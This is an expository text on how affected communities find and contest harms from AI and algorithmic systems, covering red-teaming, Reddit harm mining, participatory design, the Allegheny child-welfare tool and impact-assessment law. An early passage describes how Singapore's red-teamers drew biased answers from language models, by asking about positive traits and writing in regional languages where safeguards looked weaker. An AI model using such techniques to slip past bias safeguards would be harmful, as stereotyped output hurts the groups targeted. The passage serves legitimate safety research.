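In community red-teaming, members of an affected group make organised attempts to get a system to produce harmful output. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a large exercise like this in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* reports that 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics and sociology came from nine Asian countries, and more than 300 other people took part online. They tested four language models for stereotypes, in English and in a language of their own country.

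The experts first agreed on the three kinds of bias that most concerned them in each country.

| Country | Main concerns |
|---|---|
| China | Gender, national identity, geography |
| India | Gender, religion, caste |
| Indonesia | Religion, socio-economic status, geography |
| Japan | Gender, race or ethnicity, socio-economic status |
| Malaysia and Singapore | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
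| South Korea | Gender, geography, physical appearance |
| Thailand | National identity, socio-economic status, geography |
| Vietnam | Gender, age, geography |

A single regional test would have suited none of these countries very well. The organisers started from a widely used American benchmark for bias, which has no category for caste, so the Indian experts added one. But no country's experts put disability or sexual orientation among their top three. That may reflect who the experts were, and doesn't mean disabled or gay people in these countries are at less risk from bias.

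IMDA told the experts to behave like ordinary users instead of attackers. In half a day they drew 1,335 biased answers from the models, about 25 per expert. Questions about positive traits worked particularly well. For example, models named the South Korean province with the prettiest people, when they might have refused to name the one with the ugliest.

The experts got 86.1% of the biased answers with a single message, but the scoring system rewarded this because IMDA wanted short examples for later benchmarks. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the biased answers, which suggests that safeguards are weaker outside English, though IMDA acknowledges that testers' language skills also affected this figure. Failure rates can't be compared across languages without knowing how many attempts testers made in each.

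*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues that most states developing AI could run similar exercises. The main obstacle is the cost of having people write the questions and judge the answers, and IMDA is looking for ways to automate this work. *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a separate set of safety tests written for Southeast Asia, shows what a reusable version might look like. In its 2025 results, models still handled culturally specific risks poorly and often failed to distinguish sensitive material from clearly safe or clearly harmful material.

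Singapore repeated its exercise in 2026 with more than 80 experts, but IMDA had them look for leaks of private data instead of stereotypes. The second exercise therefore cannot show whether models have become less biased since the first.

### Looking for new harms on Reddit

All of these studies need someone to organise them, but people also describe harms online without being asked. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model picked out and summarised about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI. It then drew up 12 categories of harm with 47 subcategories from the posts, without being given an existing list.

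The researchers compared the Reddit categories with a list of 24 risks compiled by experts at MIT. The categories fully covered 13 of the risks, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. They also included several harms missing from the MIT list, such as pay systems that gig workers found unpredictable and extra work for employees when managers adopted AI too early.

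One subcategory, grief at losing an AI companion, included about 8,500 posts. The number of posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. OpenAI considered the change an upgrade. Testing either model alone would not have revealed the harm, because it came from the change between them.

The method's main advantage is speed. The researchers could see the effect of such changes within days, while revising an expert list may take years. The method also picks up some indirect stakeholders. Some people wrote about faked sexual images of themselves, and one described a colleague who had pasted more than 200 customer records into a chatbot.

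The numbers are rough. When the researchers checked 50 of the posts the model had selected, only 35 described harm from AI. They also checked 50 rejected posts and found that the model had wrongly rejected one. The model rejected about five million posts in total, so the same error rate would mean roughly 100,000 missed reports. On those figures, the model found about 80% of the relevant posts, well below the 97% the researchers measured on their balanced sample. One mistake is too little evidence for a precise estimate, but the method is clearly better at discovering kinds of harm than at counting them.

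Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues warn that their list probably underrepresents harms to older people, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities. They also left out comments and any post shorter than 50 words. Like open recruitment, the method misses people who don't know a system was involved, such as a tenant who blames the landlord for a slow repair.

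### The work of finding harms

People who examine a system for free are doing the company's testing for it, and some of the work is upsetting. One wheelchair user in Gadiraju and colleagues' study said after several stories that "this is becoming too brutal for me". Participants each received $450 for about three hours, partly because the work might upset them. That came to about $25,000 in total, which a large company could easily afford but a tenants' group could not. Shen and colleagues also worry that paying for each fault could weaken people's own reasons for looking.

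Members of a group also disagree. Some of the disabled participants excused the chatbot because they expected little from a machine, while another thought it should do better than a person because it was trained on far more text than a person could read. Differences between countries can be larger. In *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), Phutane and Vashistha compared how disabled people and language models judged hostile remarks about disability. Models from the United States tended to overstate the harm, and Indian models tended to understate it.

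One response is to stop looking for a single answer. With IndieLabel, a tool that Michelle Lam and colleagues introduced in 2022, a user rates a small number of comments. The tool then predicts how that person would rate thousands more and shows where an automated moderator's decisions differ from those predictions. A company can use the results to see whose judgement its software follows, but it still has to decide whose judgement the software should follow, which more testing cannot settle.

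### How much can happen before adoption?

Each of these methods needs a working system, but the system does not have to be in use where the evaluator works. The disabled participants tested a chatbot through an interface researchers had set up for them, and nobody depended on its answers. An organisation considering an existing product can also read what people elsewhere say about it. For example, the housing association could search for complaints from tenants whose landlords already use the repair software, then ask its own tenants to try to reproduce the problems.

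The association could also ask the supplier for early access and run a pilot in which the software grades real requests while staff keep making the decisions. Tenants would see the software's grade and the staff's for their own requests, and could submit invented requests too. Following the hospital's calculation, the association might pay 14 people from each group it was worried about. It should let them explore freely at first, then ask them to test situations from their own lives, since few people in the WeAudit research did so unprompted.

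The same arrangement would help people who normally have no access to these systems. A child-welfare agency could let parents enter made-up families into its prediction system and see how the score changes if, for example, the mother has sought help for depression. Some parents might conclude that the agency should not use such a system at all, but that question calls for a different kind of consultation.

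A pilot will still miss some harms that appear in public use. Twitter had been cropping pictures with this software for more than two years before Madland posted his, and he noticed the problem partly because he was already thinking about a similar fault in Zoom. Grief for an AI companion develops only after months of attachment. To catch such harms, the association can keep the tenants' test page open after adoption and make sure someone with the authority to change the software reads the reports.

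## Does consulting affected people change which systems are adopted?

Tenants who find a fault in the repair software still depend on someone else to act on it. Participatory design tries to give affected people more influence by having them help design a technology or decide whether to adopt it. Since the 1970s, this kind of consultation has often changed the details of a system, but it has changed the decision to adopt one mainly where the people consulted could withhold something the organisation needed.

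### Unions that could bargain over computers

In the early 1970s, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began working with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to learn how computers were affecting its members' jobs. The researchers first planned to write reports but decided that reports alone would change little, so they helped union members at several workplaces study the systems and draw up demands. They counted the union's own actions as the project's results.

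In 1975, Norway's main union and employers' federations signed a national agreement on computer systems. Employers had to tell shop stewards about a new system, in language non-specialists could understand, before putting their decisions into effect. In Sweden, a law in force from 1977 required employers to negotiate with unions before major changes at work. Employers could still go ahead if the talks failed, so workers had no general veto, but they could make ignoring them slow and costly.

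The right to bargain helped workers less when every system on the market had the same faults. In UTOPIA, a project that began in 1981, researchers and members of the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union therefore tried to design better tools for laying out newspaper pages. Suitable computers were scarce and expensive, so they used mock-ups, which Pelle Ehn and Morten Kyng describe in *Cardboard Computers* (1991). One was an empty box labelled "desktop laser printer". Typesetters could act out their work with the mock-ups and show where a design failed before anyone had written the software.

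A Stockholm newspaper tested a system based on this work, but the system never sold widely. Journalists, whose jobs it would also have changed, had no comparable part in the project. Philip Kraft and Jørgen Bansler argued in *The Collective Resource Approach* (1994) that even the Scandinavian agreements had given workers little real control over technology. Kyng disputed this. The workers they were debating had far stronger rights than most people who take part in design workshops today.

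Mock-ups and workshops spread easily to other countries, but the bargaining rights did not. In the United States, only about one worker in six belonged to a union in 1990, and researchers usually needed a manager's permission to enter a workplace. American projects more often dealt with single features and counted managers among the participants. Nurses might help arrange the screens of a records system, and probably improve them, but only after their hospital had bought the system and it was too late to influence the purchase.

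### Citizens' panels in Denmark

Unions represent workers, so they do little for people affected as patients, neighbours or consumers. From 1987, the Danish Board of Technology, a body set up by parliament, held consensus conferences for the wider public. For each one, a panel of about 14 people with no special knowledge of the technology spent two weekends learning about it and choosing questions. The panel then questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a joint report.

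Richard Sclove's *Town Meetings on Technology* (1996) credits the early conferences with influencing several decisions. Parliament left genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme, limited the use of genetic tests in hiring and insurance, and restricted food irradiation to dry spices. Parliament might have made the same decisions without the conferences, since some politicians already shared the panels' doubts.

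A panel in Boston in 1997 used the same method to discuss telecommunications, but no legislature had asked for its advice. The political scientist David Guston evaluated the panel in *Evaluating the First U.S. Consensus Conference* (1999) and found that participants had learned a good deal, but he found no effect on policy. This result is what one would expect if the link to parliament mattered more than the quality of the discussion, though one American panel is a small basis for comparison.

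The Danish government withdrew the board's public funding in 2011, and the board became an independent foundation in 2012.

### GM Nation

In 2003, the British government paid for a much larger exercise before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. An independent board ran the debate, called *GM Nation?*, for six weeks that summer. It received nearly 37,000 feedback forms, and more than half of the people who filled them in said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain.

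People who attend open meetings usually care about the subject already, so the board also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue and had them discuss it twice, two weeks apart. They were less hostile at first than the people at the open meetings, but grew more worried about the risks as they learned more.

Tom Horlick-Jones and colleagues (*The GM Debate*, 2007) formally evaluated the debate by observing the meetings and comparing the results with a national survey. In the survey, about 36% of people opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and 39% did neither. The open meetings correctly showed that opponents outnumbered supporters, but they made the public look far more decided than it was. The evaluators also criticised the short timetable. The debate ended before scientists published the results of large field trials on how the crops affected farmland wildlife.

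The government relied heavily on those trials. In March 2004 it rejected a blanket ban and approved one type of GM maize, with conditions. The manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the maize within weeks because it thought the conditions made the crop uneconomic. Farmers therefore did not grow the maize, which was the result most respondents had wanted, but the debate was at most an indirect cause. The public's evident dislike of GM crops may have made the government stricter and may also have made the British market less attractive to Bayer.

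### What the Allegheny tool computes

Families cannot opt out of the child-welfare system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 when deciding whether to investigate reports that a child may be neglected. State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, so the tool affects only the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect.

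For each child in the household, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. Its data include earlier reports, birth records and the family's contacts with courts and jail, but not race. The program converts the probability into a score from 1 to 20, and each point covers about 5% of the children in the data used to test the model. A score of 20 puts a child in the top 5%, but fewer than half of the children with that score were later removed.

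Staff see either the highest score in the household or a label, never each child's score. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a score of 18 or more in a household with a child under 16 produces a "high-risk" label and sets the decision to "investigate" unless a supervisor overrides it. The investigators who visit the family don't see the score.

The agency and a court decide whether to remove a child, so the model predicts what officials will do. The county treats removal as a sign of serious danger to the child. But if officials remove children from some families too readily, the model will learn to score similar families as high-risk.

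### Two sets of workshops

In 2018, researchers held workshops with 83 people in the United States, including families, child-welfare employees and service providers. *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they distrusted the existing system, and recommends more transparency and better communication.

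In Chouldechova's 2020 slides, *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, participants liked the idea of offering home visits to young mothers. But they saw the offer as a threat if it told a mother that women like her had a one in five chance of losing their child, and they opposed any mention of a statistical tool.

An agency could respond by removing the sentence about the tool from its letters, or by offering the visits without using a tool. A study of how to make people more comfortable will tend to favour removing the sentence, which would also leave a mother unaware that an algorithm had selected her.

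In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues asked 35 people whether child-welfare agencies should use predictive tools at all. They held seven online workshops, mostly with parents who had dealings with the system and people who worked in it, and reserved two for parents so that they could speak without officials present. Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current tools would improve outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Only one trusted child-welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions.

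Many participants proposed analyzing the system instead of families. One, who ran a private agency and had been in foster care, said that six open cases meant six times the system had failed to help a family. Others wanted software that would tell teachers and doctors when *not* to report a family, or wanted the money for prediction tools to go directly to parents. A few thought the tools could reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were under way.

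The researchers recruited more than a third of the participants through an organisation for affected parents, which also trained parent advocates, so the participants may have been unusually critical. Few had been in foster care, and none were children. The survey cannot show what most affected families think, but it shows that some object to more than the design.

Some participants were suspicious of the researchers. One wondered whether the tools' inventors were behind the workshops so they could prepare answers to likely objections. They were not, but Stapleton and colleagues considered the suspicion reasonable because most earlier research had helped agencies or worked with them. Working independently of agencies let the researchers ask a broader question, but it also meant that no agency had agreed to act on the answers.

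### The choices inside the model

The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation, examined data and model weights the county supplied. Its paper *The Devil is in the Details* argues that apparently technical choices in the model were policy decisions, and illustrates this with an invented family. Someone makes a report about a five-year-old with a score of 5, whose siblings, aged 10 and 15, have scores of 10 and 18. The oldest child's score puts the whole family in the high-risk group.

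Scoring whole households also widened racial differences. When the model scored individuals, Black and non-Black people received most scores at similar rates. With household labels like the county's, 33% of Black households counted as high-risk, compared with 20% of other households, and family size did not explain the difference.

The model also used juvenile probation records, which appeared for 27% of reported Black households and 9% of other reported households. The ACLU retrained the model without these records and measured how often it ranked a child who was later removed from home above one who was not. This figure fell from 73.9% to 73.7%. Leaving out the records would have barely reduced accuracy, and fewer families with a probation record would have received the high-risk label.

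Consulting families about this choice could have been useful. Parents don't need to understand the statistics to say whether a teenager's old probation record should count against a younger sibling, particularly if an expert tells them how little the record adds. The audit covered a version of the model used in 2021. The county has since replaced it, though the ACLU believed several of the same choices remained.

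The audit also found that some people scored up to three points higher only because an adult named in the report had used public mental-health services. In January 2023, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette published an Associated Press report that federal civil-rights lawyers were looking into possible discrimination against families with disabilities (*Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny*).

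### The county's case for the tool

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services defends the tool by comparing it with what staff did before. Staff then had the same records but little time to read them, and they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The county also points out that staff don't follow the score blindly. When a fault produced wrong scores in the first year, their decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the wrong ones they were shown.

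*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) provides the best evidence on race. It covers almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. Afterwards, that gap shrank by 3.3 points, and the racial gap in removals within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or about half. Comparing neglect reports with abuse reports, which the tool did not affect, gave a similar result for removals.

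This is compatible with the ACLU's findings, because the ACLU compared the model with other ways of building it, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had the model with staff who did not. A tool can treat Black families worse than a better-designed tool would and still be an improvement on staff working without it.

Two of the three authors belonged to the team that built the tool, and comparing periods cannot rule out every other change as the cause. A randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, which Rittenhouse and colleagues cite, partly addresses both concerns. Giving staff access to the score reduced both racial differences and hospital visits for child injuries, an outcome that does not depend on the agency's decisions. However, only 4% of the children in Larimer's system were Black, and its tool did not set a default decision.

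A smaller racial gap may also not be the improvement parents in the workshops wanted. The results suggest that the tool narrowed the gap partly by leading to investigations of more high-risk white families. This is fairer if investigations help children, but a parent who sees an investigation as a punishment would say the county had spread the harm more evenly.

In its 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that the concerns in Stapleton's workshops "did not appear justified", and that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. This is a fair reply to the claim that the tool makes disparities worse, but it doesn't answer the participants who wanted the money spent on families or wanted a say in the decision, because those are claims about values and rights. Treating the whole dispute as a lack of information repeats the deficit model.

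Consultation had some effect in Allegheny County. The county says input from frontline staff helped change its rules for using the tool's score, and it reports community engagement and an ethical review before the launch. But the tool is still in use, and the county now advises other places on similar ones, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

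A tool may have little effect on families even after an agency adopts it, because staff can ignore it. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high or very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and rarely changed a decision to match a score. They did not object to algorithms in principle, but thought the scores relied too much on a family's past and lacked context.

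### A project that residents stopped

Opponents stopped a data project in St Paul, Minnesota, before it began. The city, Ramsey County and the school district planned to combine their records to predict which children might enter the juvenile justice system, and offer them help. Critics feared that the records would reproduce existing discrimination. Minnesota Women's Press' *When Data Is Misused* notes that in 2017 the state identified 43 school districts as discriminating against students of colour in suspensions.

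Officials held a community event before approving the agreement. A senior health official, Anne Barry, later said it was "not clear that you can see the relationship" between what residents said there and the agreement. In spring 2018 an activist, Laura LaBlanc, tried to get the school board to delay its vote. According to the Star Tribune's *Ramsey County's big data plans come under fire as profiling* (2019), the school board, city council and county board all approved the agreement unanimously.

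Parents, teachers and other residents then formed the Coalition to Stop the Cradle to Prison Algorithm. By its own count, the coalition (2019) brought together more than 20 organisations and 35 other residents. It held a public summit and started work on a policy brief about other ways to help children. The mayor paused the project, and on 28 January 2019 the partners announced that they would dissolve the agreement, as Star Tribune's *St. Paul area leaders nix data-sharing agreement* (2019) reports. The board that would have overseen the data had not yet met.

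The official consultation therefore had no visible effect, and an uninvited campaign ended the project. The campaigners had some advantages over the parents in Allegheny. The officials they needed to persuade were elected, the partners had not yet built anything, and the county attorney whose office led the project said he would support a better method that did not use prediction. The cancellation does not show that the campaigners' forecast was correct, because nobody can now test whether the project would have helped children or stigmatised them.

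### Participation without power

Sherry Arnstein had advised the American government on involving residents in urban renewal. Her paper *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) describes eight levels of participation and distinguishes being heard from having power.

| Rungs, from the bottom | What citizens get |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Officials try to win them over or "cure" their attitudes |
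| Informing, consultation, placation | They can hear and be heard, but officials decide |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | They share the decision or make it themselves |

Arnstein called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Most of the workshops on child-welfare tools belong on the consultation rung of her ladder of participation. The Norwegian agreements came closer to partnership, because employers had signed a contract with an organisation that could cause them trouble. The St Paul coalition is harder to place, since officials had not offered it a role. Arnstein admitted that the ladder is a simplification and that neither officials nor citizens are a single group with one view.

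Mona Sloane and colleagues applied a similar criticism to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). People already take part in machine learning when they label images or solve the puzzles that websites use to block bots, but this gives them no say over the result. A company might hold a single workshop and then advertise its product as community-designed, which Sloane and colleagues call "participation-washing". They argue that participation can serve justice only through longer relationships in which affected people share in decisions.

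*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), by Fernando Delgado and colleagues, draws on a review of 80 research papers about participatory AI projects and interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners. Most projects asked people for their preferences or for comments on a particular part of a system, and few let them decide the system's purpose or whether to build it. Published research probably overstates how much say people usually have, because companies that consult nobody have no consultation to write about.

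### What limited consultation can still do

People may benefit from a consultation even if they cannot stop the system. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and sends it to organisations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build a model of how they thought the charity should choose where to send a donation. A program then combined the models' choices as votes. When the researchers tested it on past donations, it would have sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making volunteers travel further.

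The participants decided how to share out food, which is a narrower question than whether a charity should use an algorithm to do it. But they improved the result for people who needed the food. If the participants had refused to take part without full control, those people would have lost that improvement.

Whether this argument holds for a particular system depends on what people object to. A consultation about the screening tool's data can satisfy parents who would accept the tool without probation records. But if parents think the agency should not score families, helping to choose the data may make the tool look more legitimate without meeting their objection. An organiser can find out which objection people have by asking whether there are any conditions under which they would want the system, before asking how to improve it.

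### Who speaks for people who are not organised?

Giving a veto to anyone who turns up creates a different risk, that the best-organised group may control it instead of the group with the most to lose in total. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will organise more easily than a large group whose members each have a little.

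Katherine Levine Einstein and colleagues studied the minutes of local planning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston for *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019). Only about 15% of the people who commented on proposed housing supported it. Commenters were more likely than other voters to be older, male and homeowners. The people who might have moved into the new homes mostly did not attend, and many could not have known they were affected.

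In child welfare, children are the least organised of the people affected. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted cases in which staff dismissed a report and a child from the household then entered foster care within six months. After the tool was introduced, there were about three fewer of these cases per 1,000 reports, among both Black and white families. If the tool caused that drop and the removals were justified, letting parents veto the tool could have left some children in danger.

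Many parents would dispute that those removals were justified. Unlike Boston homeowners, most of these parents are poor and have little influence over the agency, and their objections deserve more weight than a count of supporters and opponents would give them. But the parents don't speak for every child, so a fairer consultation would also include adults who had been in foster care, some who thought the agency had removed them wrongly and some who thought it had left them at home too long.

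### When consultation has changed a decision

These cases point to four conditions that make consultation more likely to affect adoption. Suppose the housing association wants tenants to help decide whether to buy the repair software.

| Condition | Consultation likely to change only details | Consultation that could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tenants comment after the association signs the contract | Tenants meet before it invites bids |
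| Authority | A manager receives a summary of their views | The board must vote on their recommendation and publish its reasons |
| Money | The supplier explains its own product | Tenants are paid for their time and can hire an adviser |
| Refusal | Tenants choose among three products | They can also recommend keeping the call handlers |

Early consultation alone did not stop officials in St Paul from approving the plan. Affected people can gain authority over the decision through a contract, as in Norway, or through elected officials who fear losing support. A legal duty to consult can help, but it may require only a hearing.

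Money matters partly because a funded organisation can keep working after volunteers have stopped. It also affects what people can find out. The ACLU could discover how little the probation records added to accuracy only because it had data, model weights and people able to retrain a model. A parent who suspected the records were unfair could not have learned this at a workshop.

The option to refuse can be weaker than an absolute veto. The tenants could vote to postpone the purchase and list what would change their minds, such as a trial showing that the software rarely marks emergencies as routine. The association would need to let tenants who don't attend meetings vote by phone or post, and to ask separately about groups too small to win a vote. If it buys the software over the tenants' objections, it should agree to a date to check whether their predictions came true.

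## Which of these methods are used in law and in practice?

If the housing association wants to check its tenants' predictions later, someone has to write them down before the purchase. An impact assessment can serve as that record. It documents whom a system may harm and how, to inform a decision. The practice comes from environmental law. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that this law prohibits only uninformed decisions, so an agency that has properly studied the damage may go ahead even if doing so is unwise. Most AI impact assessments also leave an organization free to go ahead once it has studied the harm.

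### From a description to a decision

For the repair software, an assessment might go through these steps.

| Step | What the association records | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system and its use | The software grades requests, and call handlers act on the grades | Supplier's documents, field observation of call handlers |
| List who is affected | Tenants, neighbours, plumbers, call handlers | Stakeholder analysis, snowball sampling, open recruitment |
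| Identify possible harms | An urgent request marked routine | Anticipation methods, last winter's records, interviews with tenants |
| Judge how likely and serious they are | How often the software underrates emergencies, group by group | User studies, disaggregated evaluation, tenants' own tests |
| Choose remedies | A phone line that bypasses the software | Consultation with tenants and staff |
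| Decide | Buy, change, postpone or refuse, with reasons | The board's vote on the tenants' recommendation |
| Review | Whether the predictions came true | Complaints and repair records after adoption |

Someone could also fill in the first five rows from the supplier's brochure in an afternoon, and the finished document would look much the same. The laws on impact assessment mostly specify what the document must contain and provide much less guidance on how to gather that information.

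### Three legal instruments

| | Who must assess | When | Must affected people be heard? | Can the result stop adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Before first use, from December 2027 | No | Not by itself |
| Canada's federal directive | Federal departments | Before the system goes live, and again when it changes | Not under its assessment duties | Yes, at the highest impact level |
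| Council of Europe's HUDERIA | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Throughout a system's life | The method includes it | It has no legal force |

Article 27 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act covers most of the uses that the Act classes as high-risk. The organisation using the system must describe how and how often it will be used, who is likely to be affected, the specific harms they face, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It then sends a completed questionnaire to a national regulator, but the article does not require the regulator's approval. In similar cases, the organisation may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's provider. This saves work but risks the portability trap, because a system that suits tenants in one town may not suit those in another.

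*Proposing PaFRIA*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and colleagues, notes that the EU AI Act suggests involving stakeholders only in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duty of its own. EU data protection law requires an organisation planning high-risk processing of personal data to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". If the organisation cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator, which can prohibit the processing.

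The Article 27 duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For systems already on the market by then, public authorities have until August 2030, and other organisations are exempt unless the system's design changes significantly. The regulation also lets organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessments and requires the EU's AI Office to develop the questionnaire and an automated tool for completing it.

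Several bodies have published advice in the meantime. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note written for the European Commission's research ethics team, provides questionnaires for researchers and reviewers. It makes participation part of the assessment method, with its own section. The note states that it is not official EU guidance, and its main readers are applicants for research funding, not hospitals or councils. CECU, a Spanish consumer organisation, asks for more than the law requires in its statement *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025). It wants organisations to answer the concerns people raise, explain their decisions, and always be able to halt or refuse a system.

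In Canada, the Treasury Board Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an assessment and publish the results before it puts an automated decision system into production. Publication lets outsiders compare what the department expected with what happened. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a significant change to a system developed or bought after 1 April 2020 requires an updated assessment. Systems fall into four impact levels. The highest level needs specific authority from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, according to a draft government guide, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* The government has reviewed the directive four times, and planned to publish the latest changes in late spring 2025.

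The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called *HUDERIA* for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments and companies may use or adapt it as they like. The organisation's Committee of Ministers approved the general method in February 2025 and the first detailed part, a set of structured questions about a system's context, in February 2026. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* describes a meeting at which the later parts and an online tool were still under discussion.

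HUDERIA gives affected people the largest role, but it is not legally binding. Canada's directive lets ministers block the riskiest systems, but departments can meet its assessment requirements without consulting anyone subject to those systems' decisions.

### A toolkit for asking residents

The research institute Data & Society launched its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab in 2023 to develop assessments built around conversations with affected people. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) resulted from 18 months of trials. It is meant mainly for city employees without a large technical team. They can use it at any stage from the first idea to a crisis after launch, though earlier is better.

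The first step is to decide whom to invite. The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's *Outreach Plan* has staff choose one specific system, such as a licence-plate reader, and list the groups that usually have no part in the organisation's technology decisions. Staff then search for evidence that this kind of technology works worse for some people, and ask which local workers or residents would suffer if those problems persisted. They choose at least three groups and look for organisations that represent them, ideally with full-time staff and some interest in policy.

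Each group then meets twice. The first meeting is a 90-minute introduction to AI. The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab starts the second with a short presentation, then allows ten minutes for first reactions, 15 each for hopes, concerns and expectations, and five to close. The questions about expectations cover how the agency will use the data, who can see it, how long it will be kept and what protections the community will have. Staff analyse the answers with a template, write a report, and ideally publish it and send it to the participants. The toolkit also calls for interpreters, childcare, gift cards for participants and payment for the partner organisations.

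The method is cheap enough for a small agency to use. Its main weakness is that the agency finds affected people through existing evidence and organisations. A city following it in 2022 would have been unlikely to learn that Whisper's transcripts of people with aphasia can include words they never said, because Koenecke and colleagues had not yet run their study. People whom no organisation represents could also be left out. The outreach plan includes seeking views on whether to use the system, but none of the scripted questions for the second meeting is directly about this. An agency could easily add one. The toolkit does not measure how often a harm occurs, so an agency would still need user studies.

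### San José's street cameras

In July 2023, the city council of San José, California, told staff to find out whether cameras could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a vehicle that drove through one district, and companies used the pictures to train software to recognise objects. These included potholes and dumped rubbish, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

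*The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes how residents responded when the lab and the city's privacy office asked them about the pilot. Many participants worked for immigrant rights, and the city separately contacted organisations representing homeless people. Residents feared that the city would use the software to punish people living in vehicles instead of helping them find housing. They wanted to know whether its purpose was enforcement, safety or support, and some asked whether the city was doing enough about rising rents. Testing how accurately the software recognised a tent would not have revealed these concerns.

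While the assessment was under way, the *Guardian* ran a front-page story about the pilot, and the public reacted fiercely. The city then dropped the search for tents and lived-in vehicles and focused on road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

Young and Kneese give journalism much of the credit for the change. They work for the institute that ran the assessment, so they had more reason to exaggerate its influence than to understate it. But the article appeared before the assessment was finished, so nobody can know whether the city would have acted on the residents' concerns alone. The assessment seems to have influenced what the city did instead. City staff told the researchers that publishing the assessment earlier could have answered some of the concerns in the article.

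San José has kept consulting residents. Arias, writing for the non-profit US Ignite, says that the city used online events, street festivals and surveys to ask for views on the list of objects to detect. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes* describes later work on potholes, graffiti and dumping. Its writer, who works with the mayor's office, noticed that the city's record of complaints shows only where people report problems, and is helping to plan a citywide consultation to find the unreported ones. Residents have already suggested adding uneven pavements and blocked bike lanes. These additions are useful, but a future council could just as easily put tents back on the list.

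The lab's other two pilots involved support for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa and a wellness company in San Francisco. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports that participants warned that survivors could be traumatised again and that users could become dependent on wellness chatbots. It concludes that people do not need technical expertise to challenge the premise of a system, but that their findings have influence mainly when supported by the press or a legal duty.

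### What developers report

An organisation assessing a system depends partly on what the developer has published about it. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each subject from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for one described in enough detail to understand and put in context.

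Developers scored 0.77 on average and outside evaluators 2.64. The method probably explains part of this difference, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every subject it left out. But outsiders cannot supply all the information that developers omit, because only developers know how much energy they used or whom they paid to label data. Just 8% of developers' release reports mentioned labelling or moderation work.

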